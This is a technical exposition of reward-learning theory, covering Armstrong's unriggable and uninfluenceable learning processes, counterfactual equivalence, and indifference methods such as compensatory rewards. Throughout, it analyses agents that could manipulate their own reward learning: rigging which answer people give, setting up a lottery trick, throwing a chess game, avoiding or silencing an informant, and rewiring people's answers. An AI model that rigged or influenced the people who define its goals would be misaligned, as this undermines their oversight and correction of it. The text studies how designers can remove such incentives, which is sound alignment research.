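The same difficulty arises in an environment from Armstrong's 2017 posts. An agent can wait for a human to confirm its reward function, or it can pick one at random. Either action leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 0 stands for the reward function $R_0$ and 1 for $R_1$. The agent may prefer to pick at random because it then knows its reward function immediately.

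These posts describe an environment by means of hidden states. The environment starts in one state, each action moves it to another, and the agent sees only observations. Uncertainty about the starting state plays the same role as uncertainty about the environment $\mu$ in the notation above. Four versions of the example are useful:

- $\mu_{\text{one}}$ has one starting state, and both results are open until the agent acts.
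- $\mu_{\text{wait}}$ has two starting states, which settle what the human will answer. A random pick is still open.
- $\mu_{\text{four}}$ has four starting states, one for each combination of the human's answer and the result of a random pick.
- $\mu_{\text{link}}$ has two starting states, each of which gives the same result for both actions.

Within each version, all the starting states are equally likely. An agent that takes only one action can't tell these versions apart, because in every version each result has probability 1/2 after either action.

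Let the default policy be to wait. The table gives the probability that the counterfactual agent assigns to $R_0$.

| Version | After waiting and seeing 0 | After picking at random and seeing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu_{\text{one}}$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $\mu_{\text{wait}}$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| $\mu_{\text{four}}$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| $\mu_{\text{link}}$ | 1 | 1 |

Armstrong compared the first two rows in the June 2017 post where he claimed the equivalence. He noted that the two environments give different counterfactual rewards for the same default policy and learning process, but he did not connect this with the stratified agent.

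These differences can change what the agent does. Suppose it can then do a task that earns 1 if it matches the correct reward function and 0 if it doesn't, and waiting subtracts 0.1. An agent that accepts either result as final picks at random, because it expects 1 from doing so and 0.9 from waiting. In $\mu_{\text{wait}}$, the counterfactual agent waits, because it expects 0.9 from waiting and only 0.5 from picking at random. In $\mu_{\text{one}}$, it learns nothing from the human's answer, so it expects 0.4 from waiting and picks at random instead. A stratified agent whose causal graph treats the human's answer as settled in advance would always wait.

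### Counterfactual equivalence

The same example shows why Armstrong needed a stricter notion of equivalence than equal probabilities of histories. In 2017 he defined the probability that other actions would have led to a history $h$, given that the agent's real history was $h'$. For a choice made at the very start, it is

$$\sum_s P(s\mid h')\,P(h\mid s).$$

The agent infers the starting state from its real history, then predicts what would have followed from that state. Suppose it picks at random and sees 1. In $\mu_{\text{one}}$, the probability that the human would have answered 0 is 1/2. In $\mu_{\text{link}}$, that probability is 0, because the human would also have answered 1. Armstrong therefore treats $\mu_{\text{one}}$ and $\mu_{\text{link}}$ as different, although their histories have the same probabilities.

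By contrast, Armstrong counts $\mu_{\text{one}}$ and $\mu_{\text{wait}}$ as counterfactually equivalent. This is true only if the formula applies just to actions the agent didn't take. If the agent waited and saw 0, the formula gives the probability that it would have seen 0 had it waited as 1/2 in $\mu_{\text{one}}$ and 1 in $\mu_{\text{wait}}$. The counterfactual agent makes this calculation when it follows its default policy, so it can behave differently in two environments that Armstrong counts as equivalent.

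In his 2018 paper, Armstrong replaced this definition with one that avoids the problem. Imagine a complete list $\lambda$ of how every chance event will turn out. It gives one starting state, the next state for every combination of state, action and turn, and the observation for every combination of state and turn. (Armstrong calls such a list an environment policy.) Several agents then act separately in the same environment, and all share one list. Two environments are counterfactually equivalent for $m$ turns if, for any policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$ and any histories $h^1,\dots,h^k$ of at most $m$ turns, they give the same value to

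$$\sum_\lambda P(\lambda)\prod_{i=1}^k P(h^i\mid\lambda,\pi_i).$$

This is the probability that the first agent sees $h^1$, the second sees $h^2$, and so on. If two agents both wait, they now see the same answer in $\mu_{\text{one}}$ as well. If one waits and the other picks at random, the probability that the first sees 0 and the second sees 1 is 1/4 in $\mu_{\text{one}}$, $\mu_{\text{wait}}$ and $\mu_{\text{four}}$, but 0 in $\mu_{\text{link}}$.

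In 2017, Armstrong used counterfactual equivalence to define *uninfluenceable*. A learning process is determined by the initial state if some function $f$ assigns probabilities to the reward functions for each starting state, and the agent's probabilities after any history are the average of $f$ over the starting states still possible. A process is uninfluenceable if it is determined by the initial state in at least one environment counterfactually equivalent to the real one.

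For the process that learns only from the human's answer, for example, the initial state can't determine the reward function in $\mu_{\text{one}}$, because there is only one starting state. But it does in $\mu_{\text{wait}}$, so the process is uninfluenceable in both. A process that also accepts random picks fails the test. The initial state would determine its reward function in $\mu_{\text{link}}$, but $\mu_{\text{link}}$ is not counterfactually equivalent to $\mu_{\text{one}}$. In $\mu_{\text{four}}$, one starting state combines the human answer 0 with the random result 1, and $f$ would have to assign it both $R_0$ and $R_1$ with certainty. The same contradiction arose for the child whose parents may disagree.

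The 2020 definition, which the earlier sections used, takes the designer's set of environments as given and does not include the search for an equivalent environment. So if $\mu_{\text{one}}$ is the only possible environment, learning from the human's answer counts as influenceable, even though the agent cannot affect that answer.

### Moving all the chance to the start

Armstrong proves that for any environment and any finite number of turns $m$, there is a counterfactually equivalent deterministic environment, meaning one in which chance affects only the starting state.

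The proof builds the new environment out of the lists. Each new state consists of a state of the old environment, a complete list $\lambda$, and a turn counter. At the start, the new environment draws a list with the same probability it has in the old one. After that, whenever the agent acts, the list determines the next state and observation, the counter goes up by one, and the list stays the same.

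An agent that starts with the list $\lambda$ in the new environment sees what it would have seen in the old one if the random outcomes had been those in $\lambda$. The lists have the same probabilities as before, so every term in the sum that defines counterfactual equivalence is the same in both environments. The list needs entries for every turn, so the number of turns must be finite and the number of states grows with $m$.

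This deterministic counterpart isn't unique. For an environment with the structure of $\mu_{\text{one}}$, which has five states and two actions, the general construction produces 488,281,250 states, most of which have probability 0. Armstrong points out that a counterpart with only eight states also works, with four starting states and four outcomes as in $\mu_{\text{four}}$. Splitting any starting state into two identical copies that share its probability also gives a new counterpart.

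In a deterministic environment, a starting state fixes which history each deterministic policy will produce. Armstrong groups together the starting states that give the same history for every such policy, and proves that each group has the same total probability in every counterpart. The counterparts differ only in how they divide a group into states. He concludes that if a learning process amounts to learning about the starting state in one counterpart, it does so in all of them.

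Two starting states in the same group lead to the same history under the default policy, so $\eta_{\pi_0}$ gives them the same probabilities for the reward functions. Since each group also has the same probability in every counterpart after any given history, the counterfactual agent's behaviour doesn't depend on which counterpart the designer uses.

The designer still needs to know how chance works in the original environment. Armstrong's definition draws the results of different actions independently, even if the agent takes them in the same state. In the example with the hedge, the coin lands the same way whatever the agent does first. If the designer models this with one starting state and has the coin land after the first action, the deterministic counterpart will contain a separate coin for each possible first action. If the agent then begins by fetching its tools instead of doing nothing,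 it can't infer from the coin it sees how the coin would have landed under the default, so it hedges again.

To make the agents agree after every first action, the designer must put a single coin in the starting state, as in the split environments above. The designer can't check whether this is right from the probabilities of single histories, because they are the same with one coin or several. That requires a causal model, which the stratified agent needed from the beginning. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the counterfactual definition depends on the specific environment model, but that an equivalent one would also work. This is true in that the agent can't manipulate the counterfactual event under either model, but it may choose different actions under one than under the other.

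### Which goal does the later agent pursue?

Even in a deterministic environment, the two value formulas agree only on complete policies. A stratified agent may not be able to rely on its later self to carry out the policy it would choose now. This is the instability over time in the paper example, where the later self pursues whatever entry it reads.

The same instability explains why the lottery trick, which makes people choose $u$ exactly when the ticket wins, was worth only 0.3 to the stratified agent, compared with 0.325 for doing nothing. After a win, the agent's later self spends the money on $u$ even in worlds where people would have chosen $v$ under the default.

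A counterfactual agent would not have to make the same mistake. Suppose it has carried out the trick, but can still infer what people would have chosen, for example from an earlier draft. If the ticket wins, it spends the money on the utility they would have chosen and raises that utility to 1. If the ticket loses, $u$ is worth 0 and $v$ is worth 0.5, for an average of 0.25. Altogether it expects

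$$0.1\cdot1+0.9\cdot0.25=0.325,$$

which is what it would expect if it did nothing. It neither gains nor loses by the trick.

If it can't infer the default choice, it does worse. It now learns from people's actual choice only whether the ticket has won, so after a win it still considers $u$ and $v$ equally likely to be correct. Spending the money on $u$ is worth $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot0.5=0.75$, and spending it on $v$ is worth $\tfrac12\cdot0+\tfrac12\cdot1=0.5$. It chooses $u$ and expects $0.1\cdot0.75+0.9\cdot0.25=0.3$ overall.

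| Agent after the trick | Average if the ticket wins | Average if it loses | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified, later self follows people's actual choice | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Counterfactual, can't infer the default choice | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Counterfactual, can infer the default choice | 1 | 0.25 | 0.325 |

The first two agents get the same result for different reasons. The stratified agent's later self has a different goal, so it would spend the money on $u$ even if it had the draft. The uninformed counterfactual agent has kept its goal but lacks the evidence to pursue it well.

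The counterfactual agent is stable because it always imagines the default from the first step of the run. Armstrong and colleagues note that the value of any learning process equals the expected value of a single reward function, which scores each complete history by the average of the reward functions learned from that history. If a policy maximises the expected value of one fixed function, the agent has no reason to abandon that policy later.

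The agent would lose this stability if it recomputed its default from the current state at every step. Suppose $u$ was originally written on the paper and the agent has replaced it with $v$. If the agent now asks what will be on the paper in an hour if it does nothing *from now on*, the answer is $v$. It would then pursue $v$, even though it still uses a counterfactual formula. Conversely, a stratified agent becomes stable if its later selves keep using the first one's default, so this difference between the two designs is easy to remove.

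The two agents have different reasons to prepare for the future until a designer removes that difference. Suppose the most useful action also sets up the lottery trick as a side effect. The stratified agent would give up as much as 0.025 of expected utility to bind its later self to the utility that people would have chosen, provided the later self could find out which one that was. The counterfactual agent doesn't need to bind its later self, but if it wouldn't otherwise know what people would have chosen, it would give up the same amount to find out.

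## When does an unriggable process amount to an uninfluenceable one?

A learning process can be unriggable even though the agent's choice decides its reward function in particular cases, as it does for the child whose parents may disagree. Armstrong and colleagues show in Theorem 4 that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same optimal behaviour, but the counterpart may need different environments and reward functions. A designer who wants to keep the original reward functions needs a stricter condition than unriggability.

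### What the theorem preserves

Let $\rho$ be a learning process that is unriggable for the prior $\xi$. According to the theorem, there is another learning process $\rho'$, and a prior $\xi'$ over a possibly different set of environments, such that:

- every observation keeps its probability, so $P(o\mid h_ma,\xi)=P(o\mid h_ma,\xi')$ for every history, action and observation;
- the expected reward functions agree, so $e_\rho(h_n)=e_{\rho'}(h_n)$ for every complete history;
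- $\rho'$ is uninfluenceable for $\xi'$.

The new set can always be the set of all deterministic environments. Every policy therefore keeps its value, and the same policies remain optimal.

The theorem does not preserve the environments, the prior, or the individual reward functions and their probabilities. Even if $\rho$ is already uninfluenceable, the construction in the proof may produce a different process.

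### How the proof builds the new process

A deterministic environment fixes one observation for every sequence of actions. With two possible actions, two possible observations and two steps, there are two action sequences of length one and four of length two, so the environment fixes six observations. This gives $2^6=64$ deterministic environments, compared with 16 complete histories. Armstrong and colleagues explain the theorem by this surplus of environments over histories, which leaves a lot of freedom in choosing a reward function for each environment.

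Under the new prior $\xi'$, the observations for different action sequences are independent. Given the history so far, each next observation has the same probability as under $\xi$. An agent carries out only one action sequence, so each history is as likely under $\xi'$ as under $\xi$.

The next step is to give each environment a reward function. Let $\tau$ be the change in the expected reward function caused by one action and observation:

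$$\tau(h_mao)=e_\rho(h_mao,\xi)-e_\rho(h_m,\xi).$$

Because $\rho$ is unriggable, $e_\rho$ is a martingale, so the average of $\tau$ over the next observation is zero for every action. The proof starts from the expected reward function before the run and adds the changes for *all* action sequences, including those the agent won't carry out:

$$\eta'(\mu)=e_\rho(h_0,\xi)+\sum_{\alpha}\tau(h_\alpha^\mu).$$

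Here $\alpha$ runs over all action sequences of length 1 to $n$, and $h_\alpha^\mu$ is the history that $\alpha$ produces in $\mu$. Armstrong and colleagues add these terms one length at a time, so the proof is by induction.

Suppose the agent has reached the complete history $h_n$. The changes along its own path add up to $e_\rho(h_n)-e_\rho(h_0,\xi)$, because the intermediate terms cancel. The agent has learned nothing about the last observation of any sequence it didn't carry out, so the changes for those sequences average to zero. The average of $\eta'$ over the environments that remain possible is therefore $e_\rho(h_n)$, as the theorem requires.

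### Reward functions that nobody proposed

For the child under the prior $\xi_2$, where the parents answer independently, the expected reward function starts at $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$. Each parent who would say "banker" adds $\tfrac12R_B-\tfrac12R_D$, and each who would say "doctor" subtracts it. The table shows the result next to a second solution from Armstrong and colleagues, using the earlier values $R_B=10$ and $R_D=1$.

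| Environment | Construction in the proof | Value | Second solution | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu_{BB}$ | $\tfrac32R_B-\tfrac12R_D$ | 14.5 | $2R_B$ | 20 |
| $\mu_{BD}$ | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| $\mu_{DB}$ | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| $\mu_{DD}$ | $\tfrac32R_D-\tfrac12R_B$ | −3.5 | $2R_D$ | 2 |

If the mother says "banker", $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{BD}$ are equally likely. The average is $\tfrac12(14.5+5.5)$ in the first solution and $\tfrac12(20+0)$ in the second, and both equal 10, the value of $R_B$. If the father says "doctor", $\mu_{BD}$ and $\mu_{DD}$ are equally likely, and the average is 1 in both solutions.

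Suppose $\mu_{BD}$, one of the four equally likely environments, gets the value $x$. The mother's answer "banker" then requires $\mu_{BB}$ to get $20-x$, and the father's answer "doctor" requires $\mu_{DD}$ to get $2-x$. Keeping these values between 1 and 10 would require both $x\ge10$ and $x\le1$, which is impossible, so no solution can use only $R_B$, $R_D$ and blends of them. $R_B$ lies at one end of the range, so an average can equal it only if every part of the average equals $R_B$ or some part lies beyond $R_B$.

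These functions are harmless as long as the child uses only their averages. But $\tfrac32R_B-\tfrac12R_D$ penalizes whatever $R_D$ rewards, which neither parent asked for. A child with the second solution who somehow learned that the parents disagreed would value every outcome at zero.

Replacing the reward functions can also change whether a choice counts as sacrificing reward with certainty. In the earlier example with four reward functions, action $x$ always earns 2 and action $y$ always earns 1, although $y$ does better under every one of the four. The proof replaces them with these:

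| Observation after $x$, after $y$ | $x1$ | $x2$ | $y1$ | $y2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 | 5 |
| 1, 2 | 2 | −2 | 5 | 1 |
| 2, 1 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 2, 2 | −2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The agent still takes $x$ and earns 2. Under each new function, however, the best result of $x$ is better than the worst result of $y$, so $x$ no longer sacrifices reward with certainty. The theorem preserves the agent's behaviour, but whether that behaviour sacrifices reward with certainty depends on which reward functions one uses.

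### The ghost

In 2021, Armstrong gave a different uninfluenceable counterpart for the child. After the child chooses a parent, a ghost with its own opinion about the child's career possesses that parent and answers through them. There are only two environments, $\mu_B$ and $\mu_D$, one for each opinion the ghost might have.

The probability of $\mu_B$ must be $P(\mu_{BB})+P(\mu_{BD})$ to match the mother's answers and $P(\mu_{BB})+P(\mu_{DB})$ to match the father's. These sums are equal because the process is unriggable. Either parent now reveals the same fact, so the child can keep $R_B$ and $R_D$ and still take the first answer as final.

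An environment only specifies the probabilities of observations, so $\mu_B$ is the same environment as $\mu_{BB}$, with a story added. If both opinions are equally likely, the ghost's prior is $\xi_1$, under which the parents are certain to agree. The ghost makes the parents' answers agree and leaves the reward functions unchanged, whereas the proof of Theorem 4 keeps the answers independent and changes the reward functions to fit.

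### An environment for each reward function

The same idea works for longer runs and more reward functions, provided that the agent can't change the expected probability of any single reward function. Under this condition, one can define the probability of $R$ after an unfinished history without mentioning a policy. Call it $P(R\mid h_m)$. It is a martingale under every action:

$$P(R\mid h_m)=\sum_oP(o\mid h_ma,\xi)\,P(R\mid h_mao).$$

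For each reward function that starts with a positive probability, define an environment $\mu_R$ that makes an observation more likely if the observation is evidence for $R$:

$$P(o\mid h_ma,\mu_R)=P(o\mid h_ma,\xi)\,\frac{P(R\mid h_mao)}{P(R\mid h_m)}.$$

These numbers are never negative, and the martingale equation makes them add up to 1. If $P(R\mid h_m)=0$, the fraction is undefined, but $\mu_R$ never reaches $h_m$, so we can choose any probabilities there.

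When we multiply these probabilities along a history, all the intermediate terms cancel:

$$P(h_m\mid\mu_R)=P(h_m\mid\xi)\,\frac{P(R\mid h_m)}{P(R\mid h_0)}.$$

Now give each $\mu_R$ the prior probability $P(R\mid h_0)$. Averaging over the environments gives back $P(h_m\mid\xi)$, because the probabilities of the reward functions add up to 1 after every history. By Bayes' rule, the probability of $\mu_R$ after $h_m$ is

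$$\frac{P(R\mid h_0)\,P(h_m\mid\mu_R)}{P(h_m\mid\xi)}=P(R\mid h_m).$$

If $\eta$ assigns $R$ to $\mu_R$, learning the environment is therefore the same as learning the reward function by the original process $\rho$. This makes $\rho$ itself uninfluenceable, without changing any of its reward functions.

This reweighting is Doob's $h$-transform, and *Sampling rare trajectories using stochastic bridges* (2021) gives the same formula with the same condition. A related result in *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) is that every non-negative martingale starting at 1 is the likelihood ratio of some alternative distribution to the original one. Here the martingale is $P(R\mid h_m)/P(R\mid h_0)$ and the alternative is $\mu_R$.

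If the condition fails, the new probabilities may not add up to 1, as *Synergy of Doob Transformation and Montroll Defect Theory for Random Walks* (2025) points out for the general transform. Suppose the mother says "banker" with probability 3/4 and the father with probability 1/2. If we take 1/2 as the starting probability of $R_B$, the formula gives a probability of $\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac{1}{1/2}=1.5$ that the mother says "banker" in $\mu_{R_B}$, which is impossible.

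The condition is also necessary, because every uninfluenceable process satisfies it, and whether a process satisfies it depends only on $\rho$ and the probabilities of histories, which the new environments do not change. With two reward functions, every unriggable process meets the condition. The example with four reward functions does not, because $R_1$ has probability 1/2 after action $x$ and 0 after $y$. Only the weaker equivalence of Theorem 4 applies to it.

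### Environments that cannot exist

Armstrong and colleagues also consider a version in which the parents write down their answers, the child chooses which parent to obey, and the child then sees both answers, so it always finds out which of the four environments it is in. In $\mu_{BD}$, where the mother's answer is "banker" and the father's is "doctor", the child learns $R_B$ if it chose the mother and $R_D$ if it chose the father. No single reward function for $\mu_{BD}$ can match both, not even one outside the original range.

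The theorem still applies, because it allows twelve more environments in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. In one of them, the father's paper says "doctor" if the child chooses the mother and "banker" if the child chooses the father. Another environment makes the opposite change, so the observations keep their original probabilities. The new prior gives each of the sixteen environments probability 1/16, so the twelve that can't exist have a total probability of 3/4. Armstrong mentions in *Learning and manipulating learning* that the theorem may need such "impossible" environments.

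The ghost doesn't avoid this problem. In $\mu_{R_B}$, the papers read "banker, doctor" half the time if the child chooses its mother and never if it chooses its father, so the ghost would have to rewrite the papers after the child's choice.

### Losing at chess without influencing the reward

The chess example shows how little the label can guarantee. Swapping $R_W$ and $1-R_W$ before the coin flip leaves each with probability 1/2, so the process satisfies the stricter condition. The construction gives two equally likely environments:

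| | Coin if the agent does nothing | Coin if the agent swaps | Reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| First environment | heads, so it plays white | tails, so it plays black | $R_W$ |
| Second environment | tails, so it plays black | heads, so it plays white | $1-R_W$ |

The learning process is now uninfluenceable by the 2020 definition. Yet the agent still swaps and loses on purpose.

This behaviour looks reasonable in the new environments. In the first environment, the goal is fixed from the start, and it is for white to win. If the agent does nothing, it plays white and has to beat its opponent. If it swaps, it plays black and only has to lose. Swapping therefore changes which side the agent plays but not its goal. With an ordinary coin, the agent would stay on the same side and swapping would reverse its goal.

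Rohin Shah described a similar case in the Alignment Newsletter in 2020. A student who doesn't know which projects are hard manipulates her teacher into setting late deadlines for hard projects and early deadlines for easy ones, without changing how often each deadline occurs. Shah thought this would probably count as uninfluenceable too, depending on the exact formalisation. It does if we can choose the environments freely, because we can then suppose that the deadline was fixed and the manipulation affected how hard the project was.

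The 2017 definition in *uninfluenceable agents* doesn't allow this replacement, because it requires counterfactually equivalent environments. In the constructed environments, the coin lands one way if the agent swaps and the other way if it doesn't, while an ordinary coin would land the same way in both cases. The chess process therefore remains influenceable under that definition.

### Conditions that mention facts

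Strengthening the condition on probabilities can also rule out the swap. An early forum post, *value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, proposed this for a different example. In that example, an agent considers it equally likely that it should make a cake or cause a death, and it gets one attempt at one of them. One task always succeeds and the other succeeds with probability 0.1, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Its attempt succeeds with probability 0.55 and has an even chance of being the right task, so its expected value is 0.275.

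The agent now has a chance to overhear someone it trusts say that the right task is the hard one. Hearing this wouldn't change the probability of either goal, but it would limit the agent's expected utility to 0.1. The agent would therefore rather avoid or silence the speaker, even though its learning process keeps the expected probability of each goal constant.

The post suggests also requiring that the agent be unable to change the expected probability of combined statements, such as "cake is right and cake is hard". In the chess example, the statement "$R_W$ is correct and the coin landed heads" has probability 1/2 if the agent does nothing and 0 if it swaps, so this condition rules out the process.

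However, the condition covers only facts that don't depend on the agent's action. How an ordinary coin lands is such a fact, but how the coin lands in the constructed environments isn't, because the swap changes it. To apply the condition, the designer must already know which facts the agent can affect.

### Effects on average and in each case

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Ryan Carey drew a comparison with treatment effects that can be made precise. The *individual treatment effect* is the difference between a subject's outcome with a treatment and the same subject's outcome without it. The *average treatment effect* is the mean of these differences over all subjects. For the child, let the treatment be asking the mother instead of the father, and let the outcome be 1 if the child learns $R_B$ and 0 if it learns $R_D$.

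| Environment | Outcome if it asks its mother | Outcome if it asks its father | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu_{BB}$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $\mu_{BD}$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $\mu_{DB}$ | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| $\mu_{DD}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average effect is $P(\mu_{BD})-P(\mu_{DB})$, which is zero exactly when the process is unriggable. All individual effects are zero only if the parents are certain to agree, which makes the process uninfluenceable.

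Statisticians have long distinguished these two claims. Neyman proposed testing whether the average effect is zero, while Fisher proposed testing whether every individual effect is zero (Ding, 2014, *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference*). Fisher's hypothesis implies Neyman's, just as every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

With more than two reward functions, there is a third possibility between these. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, also list effects on the whole distribution of outcomes, which can be non-zero even if the mean stays the same. Applied to reward functions, this gives three levels:

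| The agent has no effect on | Consequence | Do the probabilities of histories settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| the average reward function | the process is unriggable | yes |
| the probability of any reward function | some set of environments makes the process uninfluenceable | yes |
| the reward function in any individual case | the process is uninfluenceable in the true causal model | no |

If an action doesn't change the probability of any reward function, we can always suppose that it makes no difference in any individual case. This is true in the story with the ghost, but the real parents may still disagree.

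Later work has also used "uninfluenceable" for the middle level. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) defines a reward as uninfluenceable if, under every policy, the probabilities of how it develops over time are the same as if the system did nothing. The chess process meets that definition without any change to its environments.

### What experience cannot settle

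Wu and Wang explain that a randomised experiment shows how outcomes are distributed under each treatment, but not how one subject's outcomes under different treatments are related. In the child's case, suppose that each parent says "banker" half the time. Then $\mu_{BD}$ and $\mu_{DB}$ have the same probability, $d$, which can be anything from 0 to 1/2. The choice of parent decides the child's career with probability $2d$, which can therefore be anything from 0 to 1.

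Every value of $d$ gives the same probabilities to the four histories. Even if a thousand such children each asked one randomly chosen parent, the answers couldn't show whether $d$ was 0 or 1/2. Judea Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) gives the general reason, which is that we can't take people who received a drug and rerun the experiment on them without it.

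Some further assumptions would settle whether an unriggable process is uninfluenceable. One that Wu and Wang list is monotonicity, which in this example could mean that the father would say "banker" whenever the mother would. Then $\mu_{BD}$ has probability 0. If the process is unriggable, $\mu_{DB}$ must also have probability 0, so the process is uninfluenceable. Determinism would also settle the question. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that in a fully deterministic causal model, the results of interventions determine every counterfactual. If an agent knows which deterministic environment it is in, its process is unriggable only if every possible action sequence leads to the same expected reward function.

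### When new information breaks the balance

The two causal models are equivalent only as long as the child can't read the mother's diary. More observations can reveal which model is true. If a ghost answers for both parents, a child who reads the ghost's opinion in the diary learns as much about the father's answer as about the mother's. If the parents answer independently, the diary makes the process riggable, as described earlier.

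Armstrong's argument that unriggable but influenceable processes are unstable depends on this difference, because only a common cause reliably keeps the parents' probabilities equal as the child learns more. In *uninfluenceable agents*, he described an uninfluenceable process as one that is unriggable in all background information about the universe.

The chess process has the same weakness. If the agent could see the coin before deciding whether to swap, it could choose either reward function with certainty, and the process would be riggable. Another early forum post, *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, imagines an AI that builds a robot to predict how people will answer and rewire them to give the opposite answer. If both answers are equally likely, this leaves the AI's expected values unchanged, although it reverses every answer. But the expected values stay unchanged only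 while the AI doesn't know the robot's prediction. Once it knows, it can choose the answer by deciding whether to let the robot continue.

New information can also make an uninfluenceable process riggable if the designer extends the process badly. In the gridworld, the standard process is uninfluenceable when the parents are certain to agree and both answers are equally likely. Suppose the agent then learns, without asking, that both parents would say "doctor". It is now in the same position as the earlier standard agent that refused to ask and took the money. If the designer had instead applied $\eta$ to everything the agent knows, $R_D$ would have had probability 1 as soon as the agent learned what the parents would say, and it would have gained nothing by not asking.

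## Can compensatory rewards do the same work?

A designer can leave the agent able to influence its reward function but use compensatory rewards to cancel whatever it would gain by doing so. The reward function can then depend on people's actual decisions, not only on those they would have made under a default policy. But compensatory rewards only remove the incentive to influence the reward function, and they give the agent no reason to find out what people want.

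Armstrong and O'Rourke call such techniques *indifference methods*. The designer can apply them to a reward function too complicated for people to understand. They have three goals:

- *Event-dependent rewards*: the agent's reward depends on an event, but the agent has no motive to make the event more or less likely.
- *Effective disbelief*: the agent acts as if an event could never happen.
- *Seamless transition*: the agent switches from one reward function to another without preparing for the switch or resisting it.

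### Events the agent cannot rig

An *indicator variable* $I_X$ for an event $X$ gives each complete history the probability that $X$ happened in that history. If someone tosses a fair coin and the agent never sees the result, the indicator for heads is 1/2 on every history.

Let $I_X^\pi(h)$ be the expected value of $I_X$ if the agent follows the policy $\pi$ after the history $h$. The event is unriggable if

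$$I_X^\pi(h)=I_X^{\pi'}(h)$$

for every history and every pair of policies. Suppose an agent receives $R_1$ if $X$ happens and a different function $R_0$ if it doesn't. Its learning process is then unriggable exactly when $X$ is. The designer can give it the *compound reward* $I_XR_1+(1-I_X)R_0$ and needs no compensation.

If $X$ is riggable, the same formula rewards manipulation. One example is the robot that hands out wristbands at a concert. Half the attendees are old enough to drink, and each looks the right age with probability 2/3. The robot loses 1 for every penalty and every request for identification, and later earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. If it decides who gets a wristband by looks, its expected reward per attendee is $-\tfrac1{300}+\tfrac12\approx0.497$. Giving everyone a wristband raises this to $-\tfrac1{200}+\tfrac{199}{200}=0.99$.

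The counterfactual agent's solution is to replace $X$ with the event that $X$ would have happened under a default policy. This achieves event-dependent rewards, but people can no longer control the agent through $X$ itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *causal counterfactual* has the same goal and keeps that control. It needs two unriggable events: $Y_1$, which guarantees $X$ whatever the agent does, and $Y_0$, which guarantees that $X$ doesn't happen. The agent receives

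$$I_{Y_1}R_1+I_{Y_0}R_0.$$

Formally, $I_{Y_1}(h)$ cannot exceed the lowest value of $I_X^\pi(h)$ across all policies, and $I_{Y_0}(h)$ cannot exceed the lowest value of $1-I_X^\pi(h)$ across all policies. Each indicator must also be statistically independent of the reward function it multiplies, and at least one of the two events must still be possible after every history.

At the concert, a human checks 1% of attendees at random, and these checks provide such events. Let $Y_1$ be the event that the human checks someone old enough, and $Y_0$ the event that the human checks someone too young. The robot's reward for drinks now counts only when one of these checks happens, and handing out extra wristbands achieves nothing in those cases because the human will remove them.

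The robot usually can't tell whether a check has happened. Suppose it gives a wristband to someone who looks old enough, and the wristband stays on without a penalty. The probability that a human checked this person and found them old enough is 2/299. If a human had found them too young, the wristband would be gone. Serving the drink is therefore worth 2/299 and refusing is worth 0, so the robot serves it. By the same reasoning, it refuses anyone without a wristband. The robot therefore serves drinks based on who actually has a wristband, but it has no motive to give out more of them.

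The method depends on an event, like the random check, that the agent can neither prevent nor rule out. If the robot saw the human go home early, both events would be impossible, and the robot would no longer care whom it served.

### Acting as if an event were impossible

To achieve effective disbelief in an unriggable event $Z$, the designer gives the agent a constant reward $c$ whenever $Z$ happens:

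$$I_Zc+(1-I_Z)R.$$

If $Z$ is a coin landing heads, the agent will bet on tails at any odds, because it gets $c$ after heads whether it loses the bet or not. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent behaves exactly like one that maximises $R$ and believes $Z$ to be impossible, so it doesn't prepare for $Z$. If $Z$ is a power cut, for example, the agent won't spend any effort saving its work first.

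The event must be unriggable here too. If the agent could cause $Z$, it would do so whenever $c$ was more than it could expect from $R$.

### Compensation at the moment of change

Suppose the agent should maximise $R$ up to step $t$ and $R'$ after that. Without a correction, it may use the first phase to make $R'$ easier to earn. Armstrong and O'Rourke add a single *corrective reward* just after the switch:

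$$C(h_{t+1})=V^*(R,h_{t+1})-V(R',\pi_A,h_{t+1}).$$

Here $V^*(R,h_{t+1})$ is the most the agent could expect under $R$ if it went on pursuing $R$, and $V(R',\pi_A,h_{t+1})$ is what it expects under $R'$ from its own policy $\pi_A$. The compensatory reward is the first amount minus the second, and it makes the transition from $R$ to $R'$ seamless. Before the switch, the two terms with $R'$ cancel, so the agent's expected total is the average of $V^*(R,h_{t+1})$ over the histories it may reach. It therefore acts as if it would pursue $R$ for the whole run. After the switch, it can no longer change the compensatory reward, so it maximises $R'$.

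Let $R$ be the robot's reward at the door and $R'$ its reward for serving drinks. Per attendee, the robot expects:

| At the door | Reward for drinks | Corrective reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wristbands for everyone | 0.995 | −1.000 | −0.005 |
| Wristbands for those who look old enough | 0.500 | −0.503 | −0.003 |

The total is just the expected penalty at the door, so the robot goes by looks.

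The same corrective reward works if people decide whether to make the switch, because the agent expects $V^*(R,h_{t+1})$ either way. It also removes the gain from the lottery trick, which relied on compensation based on what $u$ is worth *when people choose $u$*. The corrective reward is based on what $u$ is worth after the history that actually occurred. If the ticket has lost, $u$ is worth 0, and the agent expects 0.1 overall with or without the trick.

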